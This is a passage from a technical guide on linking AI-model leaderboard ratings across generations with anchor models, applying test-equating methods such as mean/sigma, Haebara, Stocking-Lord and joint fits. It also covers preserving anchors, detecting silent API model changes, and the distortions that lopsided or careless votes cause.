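The *mean/sigma* method also matches the spread of the anchors. Its slope is the ratio of their standard deviations in the two eras:

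slope = SD of old anchor scores / SD of new anchor scores = 0.400 / 0.3775 ≈ 1.060

shift = old average − slope × new average = 0.60 + 1.060 × 0.70 ≈ 1.342

A new score of 0.80 becomes 1.060 × 0.80 + 1.342, or about 2.19, and a score of 3.00 becomes about 4.52. The two methods differ by 0.09 logits (16 Elo points) for the first model and by 0.22 logits (38 points) for the second. They give the same result at the anchors' average, and the difference grows in proportion to the distance from it.

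Three anchors say very little about the slope, however. If each of the six anchor scores has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the standard error of the slope is approximately

slope × 0.1 × √(1/*Q*₁ + 1/*Q*₂) ≈ 0.27

where *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the sums of squared deviations of the anchors from their average in each era, here 0.32 and 0.285. The slope is thus 1.06 give or take 0.27. For the model at 3.00, which is 3.7 logits above the anchors' average, that uncertainty amounts to a full logit, or about 175 Elo points. The shift alone has a standard error of only 14 points.

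Leaving out the slope causes bias if the units differ, but estimating it reduces the expected error only when the true slope differs from 1 by more than the standard error of the estimate. In this example, the true slope would have to be below about 0.73 or above 1.27.

The slope can be estimated more precisely for exams. Cook and Eignor give an example with 20 shared questions. Their difficulties have a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 1.06 in one fit, and a mean of 0.43 and a standard deviation of 0.97 in the other. The slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, 1.06 / 0.97, or about 1.09. With the same error of 0.1 per question, the slope's standard error would be about an eighth as large as with the three anchors.

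A regression line through the anchors is less suitable because regression is not symmetric. The line that predicts old scores from new ones converts a new score of 3.00 to an old score of 4.49, but the line that predicts new scores from old ones converts 4.49 back to 2.95. With noisier anchors, converting a score and then converting it back would change it more.

### Matching win rates instead of scores

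Mean/sigma gives full weight to differences that barely affect win rates. If an anchor scores −4 in one era and −5 in the other, the method counts the difference as a full logit, although the anchor's win rate against an opponent at 0 changes only from 1.8% to 0.7%.

*Characteristic-curve* methods compare such probabilities. In an exam, a question's characteristic curve gives the chance of a correct answer at each level of ability. For an anchor model, the equivalent is its predicted win rate against opponents of each strength. Write *L*(*x*) for 1/(1 + e^−*x*), *sₐ* for an anchor's old score, *s′ₐ* for its new score, and *t* for an opponent's score on the old scale. The Haebara method chooses the slope *k* and shift *c* that minimise

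Σₜ Σₐ [ *L*(*sₐ* − *t*) − *L*(*k s′ₐ* + *c* − *t*) ]²

The Stocking-Lord method adds up the anchors' win rates before taking the difference:

Σₜ [ Σₐ *L*(*sₐ* − *t*) − Σₐ *L*(*k s′ₐ* + *c* − *t*) ]²

The Haebara method matches each anchor separately, whereas the Stocking-Lord method matches their total, so one anchor's excess can cancel another's shortfall. In both methods, the analyst chooses which opponent strengths *t* to include and can give more weight to those that matter for the comparison.

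In the three-anchor example, with opponents spread evenly over a wide range, Haebara gives a slope of about 1.05 and Stocking-Lord about 1.06, both close to the mean/sigma slope. These two methods often have a larger advantage over mean/sigma in exams, partly because exam models also estimate how sharply each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. This gives the curves information about the slope that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit lacks.

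### Holding the anchors at fixed values

Another method is to fix the anchor models' scores at their old values and estimate only the other models' scores from the new era's votes. The estimates are already on the old scale, so no conversion is needed.

No More Marking, which provides software for comparing pupils' work in pairs, links its judging sessions in this way. Its anchors are scripts (pieces of pupils' work) that judges compared in an earlier session. If a script had a "true score" of 4.12 in that session, the user enters 4.12 as its anchor value, and the software rescales the rest. No More Marking advises against relying on a single script and reports that links have been very stable when one in five scripts in the new session was an anchor.

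Fixing the anchors keeps published scores unchanged, which is convenient for a leaderboard, but it treats those scores as exact. In the three-anchor example, the new votes put the top and bottom anchors 0.75 logits apart, while their fixed scores are 0.80 apart. Because of this mismatch, each new model's shift depends on which anchors it met most often. The shift falls between 1.25 and 1.35 logits, the smallest and largest differences between the anchors' fixed scores and their new estimates. Fixing the anchors also does not correct the unit, because the new votes still determine how far a new model is from the anchors.

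| Method | New score of 0.80 becomes | New score of 3.00 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 2.10 | 4.30 |
| Mean/sigma | 2.19 | 4.52 |
| Haebara | 2.18 | 4.49 |
| Stocking-Lord | 2.19 | 4.52 |
| Fixed anchors | 2.05 to 2.15 | 4.25 to 4.35 |

### Holding them softly

A penalty can pull the anchors towards their old scores without fixing them there. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts compared pairs of paintings and also rated each painting from 1 to 5. The paintings whose ratings varied least among the experts became anchors, with target scores *q̄ₐ* taken from those ratings. One of their two methods then chose the scores *q* that maximise

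log-likelihood of the comparisons − λ Σₐ (*qₐ* − *q̄ₐ*)²

with λ = 0.1. To link eras, the targets would be the anchors' old scores.

The strength λ controls how much the anchors can move. As λ approaches zero, the new votes alone determine the gaps between models and the penalty determines only the overall level, so the result is the mean shift of 1.30. A very large λ fixes the anchors. In between, the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior around each target with variance 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.1, the prior's standard deviation is 2.2 logits, or nearly 390 Elo points, so it constrains the anchors only weakly. If an anchor's old score has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the matching value is λ = 50.

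Zhao and colleagues also ran an Elo-style method that nudges the anchors back towards their targets after each pass through the data. The two methods' final scores differed by an average of 0.282 on the five-point scale without anchors and 0.157 with them. Some of this agreement would occur even if the targets were wrong, because both methods pull towards the same targets.

### Fitting all eras together

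A *joint fit* pools the votes and gives each anchor a single score for all eras. It chooses the scores *s* that maximise

log-likelihood of the old votes + log-likelihood of the new votes

A joint fit to the pooled outcomes puts every model on one scale, so no conversion is needed. It requires only that the pooled outcomes be strongly connected, whereas separate fits require strong connection within each era. The joint fit also weights each anchor by how much information its votes provide, and it directly gives the standard error of the difference between any old model and any new one.

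An ordinary joint fit assumes the same unit in both eras. To relax this assumption, the analyst can give the new era a multiplier γ, as Xu and colleagues did for each judge, and keep the old era's multiplier at 1. The slope is then 1/γ. A few closely spaced anchors will determine γ as poorly as they determine the mean/sigma slope.

Joint fits can be large. *Equitable Test Equating* describes one that the University of Chicago's Center for School Improvement used to put 36 overlapping maths tests on a single scale, with 3,000 questions and 12,000 pupils from eight grades. The tests became steadily harder, and each group of pupils took only a small part of the material, much as each generation of AI models is compared mainly with its contemporaries.

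### Chaining several eras

With three or more eras, the analyst can convert each to the one before it. If *k*₁ and *c*₁ are the slope and shift from the second era to the first, and *k*₂ and *c*₂ those from the third to the second, a third-era score *x* becomes

*k*₁(*k*₂*x* + *c*₂) + *c*₁ = *k*₁*k*₂*x* + *k*₁*c*₂ + *c*₁

The slopes multiply, so five conversions that each stretch the scale by 5% too much stretch it by 28% too much in total. Random errors in the shifts grow more slowly. Five independent shifts with a standard error of 14 Elo points each give a combined error of about 32.

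Exam boards limit this build-up by linking each new version to several old ones. According to Moses, from 1994 to 2016 the SAT, a US college admissions test, linked new versions to four old ones. The extra links also show when an earlier conversion was faulty. For AI models, this means keeping some anchors for more than two eras, so that the fifth era links directly to the third as well as the fourth. A joint fit uses all such links automatically.

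### Evidence on which method works best

Benton and Carroll ran the largest comparison, at Cambridge University Press & Assessment. They took 1,000 real exams, each with at least 5,000 candidates, and split every exam into two versions that shared between 18% and 40% of their marks. They drew one group of 50 to 2,000 candidates for each version. The groups were either similar in ability or differed by about 0.4 or 0.8 standard deviations on average. Because every candidate had answered all the questions, the full data showed how scores on the two versions corresponded. They tested 69 methods against that correspondence in 60 scenarios.

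For models in the Rasch family, which are the most similar to the Bradley-Terry model, joint fits had a lower average error in every scenario than separate fits linked by the Haebara or Stocking-Lord method. The differences were small, both for these models and for more flexible ones that let questions differ in how sharply they separate candidates. The table below gives the average error of one of the more flexible models as a percentage of the maximum mark, with a 25% overlap between versions.

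| Candidates per version | Medium ability gap: joint fit | Medium gap: Stocking-Lord | Large gap: joint fit | Large gap: Stocking-Lord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 1.41 |

The gap between the groups affects the error far more than the choice between these two methods. Going from a medium to a large gap raises the error by roughly half or more, while a joint fit lowers it by at most 5%. Links between AI generations could therefore have larger errors, because the generations may differ by much more than the groups in these exams.

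The amount of data also affected which model did best. With 50 or 100 candidates per version, a jointly fitted Rasch model or one of a few other simple methods usually had the lowest error. With 500 or more, the flexible models generally did best when the groups differed in ability. This supports the caution about slopes, since estimating an extra parameter requires enough data. Benton and Carroll suggest that a Rasch model, ideally jointly fitted, is a good default.

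The study's design favours joint fits in one respect. Both versions came from a single exam that the same candidates sat on the same occasion, so a shared question could not change its meaning between versions, as an anchor in preference data can between model generations.

Simulations also tend to favour joint fits. In *Separate Versus Concurrent Estimation of IRT Item Parameters*, Hanson and Beguin (1999) simulated answers to two 60-question tests that shared 10 or 20 questions. Each test had 1,000 or 3,000 candidates, and the groups were either equal or one standard deviation apart. The joint fit had the lower error in most conditions. The main exceptions came from one of the two programs when the groups differed, and most of those joint runs had not fully converged. The choice of conversion method mattered more than the choice between joint and separate fits, as Haebara and Stocking-Lord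 both had much smaller errors than mean/sigma.

Hanson and Beguin still advised against abandoning separate fits. Hanson had seen several cases in which comparing the two sets of estimates for the shared questions exposed serious problems that a single set would have hidden. They also noted that their simulated answers came from the same model they fitted, and that real answers would fit it less well.

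Beguin and Hanson (2001), in *Effect of Noncompensatory Multidimensionality on Separate and Concurrent Estimation*, simulated answers that depended on two skills and fitted models that assumed one. They based the questions on Dutch school exams in English, German and French. Even with the wrong model, the joint fit's error was generally no higher than that of separate fits, although separate fits did slightly better in a few cases. A model with both skills usually did better than either. Beguin and Hanson also cite their earlier study with Cees Glas, in which both one-skill methods had very large errors in some conditions where the groups differed, so fitting separately does not correct for a model that leaves out something important.

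Equating methods can give very different results over a long period. Kim, Gao and Kim (2017), in *Robust IRT Scaling*, linked 45 sittings of a US licensing exam from 1992 to 2014 to the scale of the most recent one. They compared chaining separate fits, converting many separately fitted tests at once, and fitting tests jointly. All three methods gave similar results for recent tests. For the autumn 1992 test, however, the first two implied that 10.5% of candidates would have failed, while the joint method implied 24.4%.

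Nobody knows which figure is right, because there is no direct comparison between the candidates of 1992 and 2014. Kim and colleagues did not find the cause of the discrepancy. The exam's content and question types had changed in 2009. A single joint fit of the older tests had also failed to run, so they had to split those tests into three blocks. The two separate-fit methods agreed, but this is weak evidence for them because both started from the same estimates for each test. An analyst who had run only one method would have seen no sign of a problem.

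### When to use a joint fit

The case for a joint fit is stronger in one way for preference data than for exams, because strongly connected outcomes have only one best fit. This makes the convergence failures seen in some exam studies much less of a concern. The remaining danger is that a fault in one era can change scores in the other.

Suppose anchors P and Q split their 100 votes against each other evenly in the old era. Old model X was level with P, old model Y was level with Q, and no other votes connect X with Y, so the old data put X and Y level. In the new era, the prompts change in a way that suits P, which wins 64% of 10,000 votes against Q. P has now won 6,450 of the 10,100 pooled votes, a lead of 99 Elo points. A joint fit to both eras therefore puts X 99 points ahead of Y, although neither model has received a new vote.

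With separate fits, X and Y would stay tied, and the new votes could affect only the shift and slope. Fixed anchors would also protect the old scores, but the whole discrepancy would then fall on the new scores. New votes often far outnumber old ones, so the old scores are usually more vulnerable.

A reasonable procedure is to start with separate fits, even if the final scores will come from a joint one:

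1. Fit each era alone and calculate every anchor's old score minus its new score.
2. If the differences agree within their standard errors, use a joint fit with one unit for all eras.
3. If the differences rise or fall steadily with the anchors' scores, the units probably differ. Add a multiplier for the new era if the anchors can determine it precisely enough.
4. If one anchor stands out, it may have drifted. Refit with that anchor as two separate items, one per era, so that it no longer ties the scales together.
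5. If the anchors disagree with no clear pattern, keep the fits separate, use a mean shift, and include the disagreement in the reported error.

In the three-anchor example, the differences range from 1.25 to 1.35 logits, and each has a standard error of 0.14. Chance could easily produce that spread, so a joint fit with one unit is the natural choice. The mean/sigma result is still worth reporting beside it, because it shows that a 6% difference in units would add 38 Elo points to the rating of the model at 3.00.

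A joint fit is impossible if the old votes are gone and only the published scores remain. Soft anchors are then the closest substitute, with each anchor's λ set from its published standard error. If the standard errors are missing too, a mean shift at least has assumptions that are easy to see.

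## Choosing and preserving anchors

Anyone collecting preference data in 2026 can make it much easier for a group in 2029 to link to it by preserving more than the votes. The later group also needs something from 2026, such as a live model, a copy of an open model, or a set of stored responses, to compare with its own models.

### What to keep

The easiest anchor is a model that a company already serves through an API, an interface that lets programs send it prompts over the internet. The model can answer any new prompt, and its users don't have to store or run it. However, the provider may retire the model or change it without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model served under the name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 whose configuration differs from last month's, though the provider may consider it the same model.

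To measure how often such changes happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities that each model assigned to the most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) of its reply. Log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the team flagged only shifts far larger than an endpoint's usual variation.

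They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about an 8% chance of staying unchanged for three years. The rate varied greatly between providers, with 9 suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years at Fireworks and none in 6.9 at OpenAI. When the team asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

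Hourly checks of this kind cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but they need log probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only the output text. It searches for prompts where two or more next tokens are almost tied for most likely, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter the output. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that such prompts may have to be found again after each change, and uses one fixed set instead.

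An alarm doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. One change that Chauvin and colleagues flagged was probably just a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Judges can then compare the model's new answers with answers saved at the start. An unchanged model should win 50% of 400 votes, give or take 5 percentage points, so this check can detect a drift of about 35 Elo points.

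Keeping the weights of an open model (the numbers that training produced) removes the risk that a provider will withdraw it. The model can still answer new prompts, but the weights alone do not determine its answers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Providers can change the software, the hardware or the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), or switch to a quantized version, which stores the weights less precisely. It is therefore worth saving:

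- the exact weights file, with a checksum to show that it is intact
- the system prompt and the template that formats each message
- the sampling settings, such as temperature and maximum length
- the versions of the serving software and the type of hardware
- answers to a fixed set of prompts, generated while the era's votes were coming in.

The saved answers allow the same 400-vote check when someone runs the model again on newer machines.

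Stored responses are the only anchors that cannot change. They also take up little space, since 50 models answering 1,000 prompts produce a few hundred megabytes of text. It makes sense to store answers from every model in the era, because nobody knows which models later researchers will care about, and some will soon be unavailable.

Stored responses are limited by their fixed prompts. Questions from 2026 may poorly represent what people ask in 2029, and a stored response can't include answers to new follow-up questions. New models may also have trained on the prompts. Exam boards have a similar problem when they reuse questions. *A review of the effects on IRT item parameter estimates* (Michaelides, 2010) lists changes in teaching, wording, position and exposure among the factors that can change a question's estimated difficulty.

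One precaution is to publish a random half of the prompts and keep the rest private. If a new model's lead over the stored answers is clearly larger on the published half, the model has probably benefited from seeing those prompts. With 500 votes on each half, split nearly evenly, the standard error of the difference is 22 Elo points, so the test can detect an advantage of about 45 points.

The safest plan is to store responses from every model and keep several open-weight models that can answer the later era's prompts. API models are useful additional anchors while they remain available.

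### Why several anchors are better than one

An anchor can do better or worse in a new era for reasons unrelated to the models it meets, such as a silent update or new prompts that happen to suit it. Suppose these changes have a standard deviation of τ logits and are independent between anchors. With *m* anchors and *n* near-even votes for each of them in each era, the variance of the estimated shift is about

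(τ² + 8/*n*) / *m*

The term 8/*n* comes from chance variation in the votes, with 4/*n* from each era. More votes per anchor reduce only this term, while more anchors reduce both terms. The next table gives the standard error of the shift in Elo points, assuming τ is 0.2 logits (35 Elo points).

| Number of anchors | 400 votes per era in total | 4,000 votes per era in total | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
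| 1 | 43 | 36 | 35 |
| 5 | 29 | 17 | 16 |
| 10 | 27 | 13 | 11 |

With 400 votes on a single anchor, the error is 43 points. Collecting 4,000 votes on that anchor reduces the error only to 36 points, while dividing the original 400 among five anchors reduces it to 29. If anchors never drifted, dividing the votes would make no difference.

Michaelides and Haertel (2004) measured this kind of error in *Sampling of Common Items* by treating the shared questions in a US statewide test as a sample from all the questions that could have served. The error from the choice of questions was about as large as the error from the sample of candidates, so the usual standard error covered only about half of the variance. Testing more candidates does not reduce the error from the choice of questions. That error matters little for one pupil's score, which has much larger errors from other sources, but it can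 dominate the error in a group's average. A model's score is more like a group average, because it summarises thousands of votes. *Selection of Common Items as an Unrecognized Source of Variability* (2014) likewise found that equally suitable sets of anchors give different conversions even when the error in each anchor's estimate is negligible.

The 1,000-exam study by Benton and Carroll shows how a short anchor can limit the value of more data. They tested one traditional method on groups that differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. When shared questions made up 18% of each version, raising the number of candidates from 50 to 2,000 reduced the median error only from 8.1% to 6.5% of the maximum mark. With 40% shared, the same increase reduced it from 6.8% to 3.3%. Anchor length mattered much less when the groups were similar or when the method was a jointly fitted Rasch model. Ricker and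 von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, also found that bias tended to grow as the anchor got shorter.

The language model benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with a single anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared rankings based on different numbers of anchors with a ranking based on all pairs of 22 models. With one randomly chosen anchor, the average rank correlation was 0.92, and adding anchors made it higher and less variable. With only the strongest model as the anchor, the correlation was 0.82. These models were all from about the same time, so the experiment tested rankings within an era rather than links between eras.

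Two anchors are enough to reveal a disagreement, but finding the faulty one usually takes at least three.

The rule for linking exams, which calls for at least 20 shared questions or 20% of the test, is easy to meet with stored responses. Few projects could maintain 20 anchor models, but they need fewer because each model's score already averages over many prompts. Six is a reasonable number. An unnoticed 100-point jump in one of the six would throw off the average shift by about 17 points, and comparison with the other five makes such a jump easier to spot.

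### Matching the content

Moses recommends that anchor questions represent the test's content, have a similar average difficulty, and appear in similar positions on both versions. If the anchor is a separate section, candidates should not be able to recognise it, because they might not try as hard if they did.

Judges should see stored answers in the same format as new ones, in random order and without model names. They may still recognise a stored answer, for example if it describes an old event as recent, so prompts that invite such answers are best left out.

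The mix of prompts can also bias the link. Suppose a new model leads an anchor by 1.5 logits on coding and 0.9 on writing, and people use models equally for both. The average lead is 1.2 logits. If 80% of the anchor prompts are about coding, the estimate is 1.38, which is 31 Elo points too high. *Linking Composite Scores* (2016) found that an inadequate anchor is likely to add bias when tests measure several skills and differ in their mix of content.

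Wolkowitz and Davis-Becker (2015), in *Evaluating Common Item Block Options when Faced with Practical Constraints*, found in data from several professional exams that the proportions may not have to match exactly. For preference data, having enough prompts in every major category and labeling each prompt's category matter more, because the analyst can then reweight the categories to match later use.

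### Do anchors need the full range of difficulty?

Exam boards traditionally made the anchor a *minitest*, a small copy of the full test with the same average difficulty and the same spread of difficulty. A *miditest* has the same average, but its questions cluster around medium difficulty. It is easier to assemble because very easy and very hard questions are scarce.

Sinharay and Holland (2006), in *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating*, found that anchors with less spread in difficulty did as well as minitests on both bias and standard error. In *The Correlation Between the Scores of a Test and an Anchor Test* (2006), they found that scores on these anchors consistently correlated more highly with full-test scores than minitest scores did. *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating* derived the same preference for medium difficulty from several exam models, including the Rasch model.

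*Further Study of the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating* disputes part of this. It shows that a miditest does not generally maximise the correlation, which depends on how reliable the anchor is and how closely the skill it measures matches the one the full test measures. *Equating With Miditests Using IRT* found in simulations that the two types of anchor performed about equally well in most conditions. The evidence supports dropping the requirement to copy the full test's spread of difficulty, but it doesn't establish that clustering is better.

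For models, this means a link that estimates only a shift does not need anchors from the top and bottom of the leaderboard. Wide spacing helps when estimating a slope, because the slope depends on the distances between anchors. If each anchor's score has a standard error of 0.1 logits in each era, six anchors spaced evenly over about 90 Elo points give the slope a standard error of 0.34. Spacing them over about 430 points reduces it to 0.07.

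"Medium difficulty" also means something different for models, because the middle of one generation's range may be near the bottom of the next. Anchors for a future link should therefore come from the upper part of today's range. Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice of anchor must change as the models being ranked improve.

### Choosing different kinds of models

The formula for the shift's variance assumed that anchors drift independently. If their drifts have a correlation of ρ, the τ² part of the variance becomes

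τ² × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) / *m*

With τ at 0.2 logits and unlimited votes, six independent anchors give a standard error of 14 Elo points. If the anchors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises to 27 points, and adding more anchors with the same correlation cannot reduce it below about 25.

Models from one developer are likely to drift together because they have similar training and often the same serving system. Anchors with the same style cause a similar problem. If every anchor writes long answers full of headings and judges come to prefer short ones, all the anchors will lose votes, and the new models will seem to have improved more than they have. A good set therefore includes models from several developers, with different strengths, answer lengths and amounts of formatting. It should also include anchors unrelated to the models of most interest, since direct votes between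 versions of one model tend to be unusually lopsided.

ETS, a US testing organisation, has studied a related use of different anchors. Moses, Deng and Zhang (2010), in *The Use of Two Anchors in Nonequivalent Groups With Anchor Test*, start from the concern that a single anchor gives biased results when the groups are extremely different or when the anchor only weakly measures what the tests measure. They compared three ways of using two anchors in two examples:

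- *Poststratification* reweights the groups so that their anchor scores have the same distribution.
- *Imputation* uses the anchor scores to fill in results for the test that a group did not take.
- *Propensity score matching* combines the anchor scores into the estimated chance that a candidate belongs to one group rather than the other, then matches candidates with similar chances.

These methods need many candidates with a score on each anchor, so they can't be applied directly to a leaderboard with a few dozen models. The reason for using two anchors still applies, because generations of models differ greatly and a single anchor may represent only some of what judges value. For example, an analyst could calculate the shift separately from anchors that are strong at coding and anchors that are strong at writing. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the shift depends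 on the kind of work and a single overall figure is not enough to describe it.

### Replacing anchors on a schedule

Even a well-preserved anchor becomes less useful as new models outclass it. A project can replace its anchors gradually, so that old and new ones overlap.

In the timetable below, each generation's average is 200 Elo points above the last, and each anchor is 100 points above its own generation's average. Six anchors start in era 1. Three leave after era 2 and three after era 3. Three new anchors join in each later era and stay for three eras. "Current" means the anchor is one of that era's new models and gets enough votes without extra ones. The numbers are the extra votes each older anchor needs to be measured as precisely as with 400 even votes.

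| Anchors | Era 1 | Era 2 | Era 3 | Era 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three from generation 1 | Current | 430 each | – | – |
| Three more from generation 1 | Current | 430 each | 780 each | – |
| Three from generation 2 | – | Current | 430 each | 780 each |
| Three from generation 3 | – | – | Current | 430 each |
| Three from generation 4 | – | – | – | Current |
| Total extra votes | 0 | 2,580 | 3,630 | 3,630 |

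Six anchors join each era to the next, and three also join it directly to the era after that. This requires 9,840 extra votes over four generations. In an era with 100,000 votes, 3,630 is less than 4%.

Keeping the original six anchors throughout would require 19,140 votes. By era 4 they would be 500 points behind the average model and win about 5% of their votes, so each would need 1,980 votes. In a fifth era, the six would need about 35,000 votes in total.

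The plan that needs the fewest votes (7,740) is to choose six new anchors in every era and use each set for only one link. With the same drift as before (τ = 0.2), the standard error of the total shift from era 1 to era 4 would be 30 Elo points, against 28 for the overlapping timetable. The main benefit of the overlapping timetable's 2,100 extra votes is therefore the direct links across two eras, which can reveal an error in one of the shorter links. The overlapping anchors also differ more in strength, which helps to estimate a slope.

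Starting a new era with roughly each generation of models is a sensible compromise between keeping ability gaps small and limiting the number of links. Ngerano (2019), in *Optimal Characteristics of Anchor Tests in Vertical Scaling*, simulated scales that cover several school grades, which resemble successive generations of models. The most reasonable results came from conditions that included a small gap in ability between grades, which favours short eras. But Moses notes that testing programmes with frequent new versions and smaller groups accumulate more drift, because they need more links and each link is less precise.

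API models may not last for three eras, so each group of three anchors should include at least one open-weight model. If a live anchor disappears early, its stored responses can take its place on the fixed prompts. If monitoring shows that an anchor has changed, the analyst can treat it as a new model from that date and introduce its replacement earlier than planned. The replacement must receive votes before the old anchors leave.

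## When anchors are much weaker or stronger than the responses compared

As newer models outclass an anchor, estimating the gap between them takes more and more votes, which is one reason to replace anchors on a schedule. Extra votes solve only part of the problem, because when an anchor is several hundred Elo points weaker than its opponents, a few careless judges or a slight error in the curve that converts win rates to Elo can distort the estimated gap by more than chance would. An anchor that is much too strong causes the same problems.

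Most examples below use a gap of 800 points between an old model and a new one. If each generation improves by 200 points, that is four generations of progress.

### Lopsided votes carry little information

Each vote adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the precision of a comparison, where *p* is the stronger side's win rate. This amount shrinks quickly as the gap in strength between the two sides grows.

| Gap in Elo points | Stronger side's win rate | *p*(1 − *p*) | Votes needed to match 400 even ones | Chance of no upset in 100 votes |
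|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 400 | Almost 0 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 548 | Almost 0 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 1,210 | Under 0.1% |
| 600 | 97% | 0.030 | 3,365 | 4% |
| 800 | 99% | 0.0098 | 10,200 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.0031 | 31,800 | 73% |

At a rating gap of 800 points, a vote carries about 4% as much information as a vote between equals. The stronger side wins nearly every time, so the estimate depends on a few upsets.

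Leaderboards can hide this loss by reporting errors in percentage points. An early AlpacaEval leaderboard gave GPT-4 a 95.3% win rate against the benchmark's baseline model, with a standard error of 0.7 points. Guanaco 65B, an open model, had a 71.8% win rate with a standard error of 1.6 points. GPT-4's standard error is less than half of Guanaco's in percentage points, but about twice as large in Elo points (27 versus 14).

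### When the weaker side never wins

If the votes include no upsets, the gap has no finite estimate. A 95% chance of seeing at least one upset requires about 300 votes when the gap is 800 points and about 950 when it is 1,000 points.

Even when an upset does occur, the estimate is crude. One upset in 100 votes gives a gap of 798 points, two give 676 and three give 604, with no possible values in between. All of these are below the true gap of 800, so an analyst who repeated the study many times and discarded the infinite results would get an average of about 737 points, which is 63 too low. Discarding anchors because they "failed to converge" has the same effect, since it removes the anchors that happened to show the largest gaps.

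### Careless votes shrink large gaps

If a share ε of votes are careless, and so no better than coin tosses, the observed win rate is

(1 − ε) × *p* + ε/2

With ε at 4%, a true win rate of 99.0% is observed as 97.0%. This triples the number of upsets and reduces the estimated gap from 800 points to 607. The observed win rate cannot exceed 98%, so the estimated gap cannot exceed 676 points, however far apart the models are.

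Shorter steps shrink much less. If an anchor lies midway between the two models, each 400-point step shrinks to 368, for a total of 736 instead of 800. Four 200-point steps give 761. Very short steps would still total only 768, because careless votes shrink even the smallest gaps by 4%. This 4% is the same for every small gap, so it amounts to a change of unit, which a slope can correct.

Easy prompts can have the same effect as careless judges. If 4% of prompts are so easy that any two models answer them equally well, votes on those prompts split evenly even when every judge is careful.

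The frequency of careless votes is hard to estimate. AlpacaEval asked four crowdworkers to judge each of about 650 pairs of answers, and one person's choice matched the majority of the other three only 65.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement is probably honest disagreement about similar answers, so ε can't be estimated from this figure.

A more direct test for AI judges is to swap the order of the two answers and see whether the verdict changes. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tried this on sets of three models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. Averaging the two orders then often gave a preference near 50%, which distorts the estimated gap much as random verdicts would. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent. Both judges were also usually most consistent on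 the pair of models furthest apart. A constant ε may therefore exaggerate the problem for a good AI judge, though not for human visitors who click without reading, because they are equally careless whatever the gap.

The analyst can correct for ε by including it in the model if its value is known, but the correction for a direct comparison is extremely sensitive to errors in that value. The table shows the estimated gap when the true gap is 800 points and the true ε is 4%.

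| Share of careless votes the analyst assumes | Direct comparison | Two steps of 400 | Four steps of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 607 | 736 | 761 |
| 2% | 677 | 766 | 780 |
| 4% | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 5% | 929 | 819 | 810 |

One way to measure ε is to include pairs where one answer is plainly broken and count how often judges choose it. With 1,000 such pairs, the estimate would be 4%, plus or minus about 0.9 percentage points. Correcting the direct comparison with this estimate would still leave it uncertain by about 100 Elo points, compared with about 10 for the four-step chain. Shorter steps are therefore a better defence than a correction, although there is no reason not to use both.

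### The curve matters most where there are fewest votes

Curves that match for models of similar strength can imply very different gaps between models that are far apart. In the next table, all three curves give a 76% win rate for a 200-point lead. The Cauchy curve is an extreme case that approaches 100% very slowly.

| Win rate | Lead under the logistic curve | Lead under the normal curve | Lead under the Cauchy curve |
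|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 72 | 61 |
| 76% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 382 | 363 | 579 |
| 99% | 798 | 660 | About 6,000 |

The normal and logistic curves differ by 19 points at a 90% win rate and by 138 points at 99%.

Using the wrong curve can bias the estimate in the opposite direction from careless votes. Suppose the normal curve is right and the true gap is 800 points. An analyst using the logistic curve would estimate about 1,050 points from direct votes and about 850 through a midway anchor. Four steps of 200 points would give 800, because the two curves agree at gaps of that size. An analyst who sees only one lopsided win rate can't tell which error is present or whether the two cancel.

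Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, proposes learning the curve from the data:

1. Fit the scores with the logistic curve.
2. Hold the scores fixed and find the curve that best matches the observed win rates. The only rules are that a larger lead never means a lower win rate and that the two sides' chances add up to 1.
3. Refit the scores with the new curve, and repeat.

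In simulations where the true curve was Cauchy, this often improved predictions for pairs that had never met, though too many repetitions overfitted the data. Yamasaki also tested the method on football, baseball and tennis results. It helped across the widest range of conditions in tennis, where only 2,522 of the 104,196 possible pairs of players had met. It also improved the ranking in most cases.

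The learned curve is flat beyond the largest gap between any two items compared, which limits its use for linking eras. If no votes compare models more than 400 points apart, it predicts the same win rate for a lead of 400 as for a lead of 800. Flat stretches also mean that a difference in score no longer measures a distance, and Yamasaki ranks players by their average predicted win rate instead. A learned curve is therefore a good check on the logistic curve within the range of gaps that the votes cover, but it can't measure a wider gap.

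### How long should each step be?

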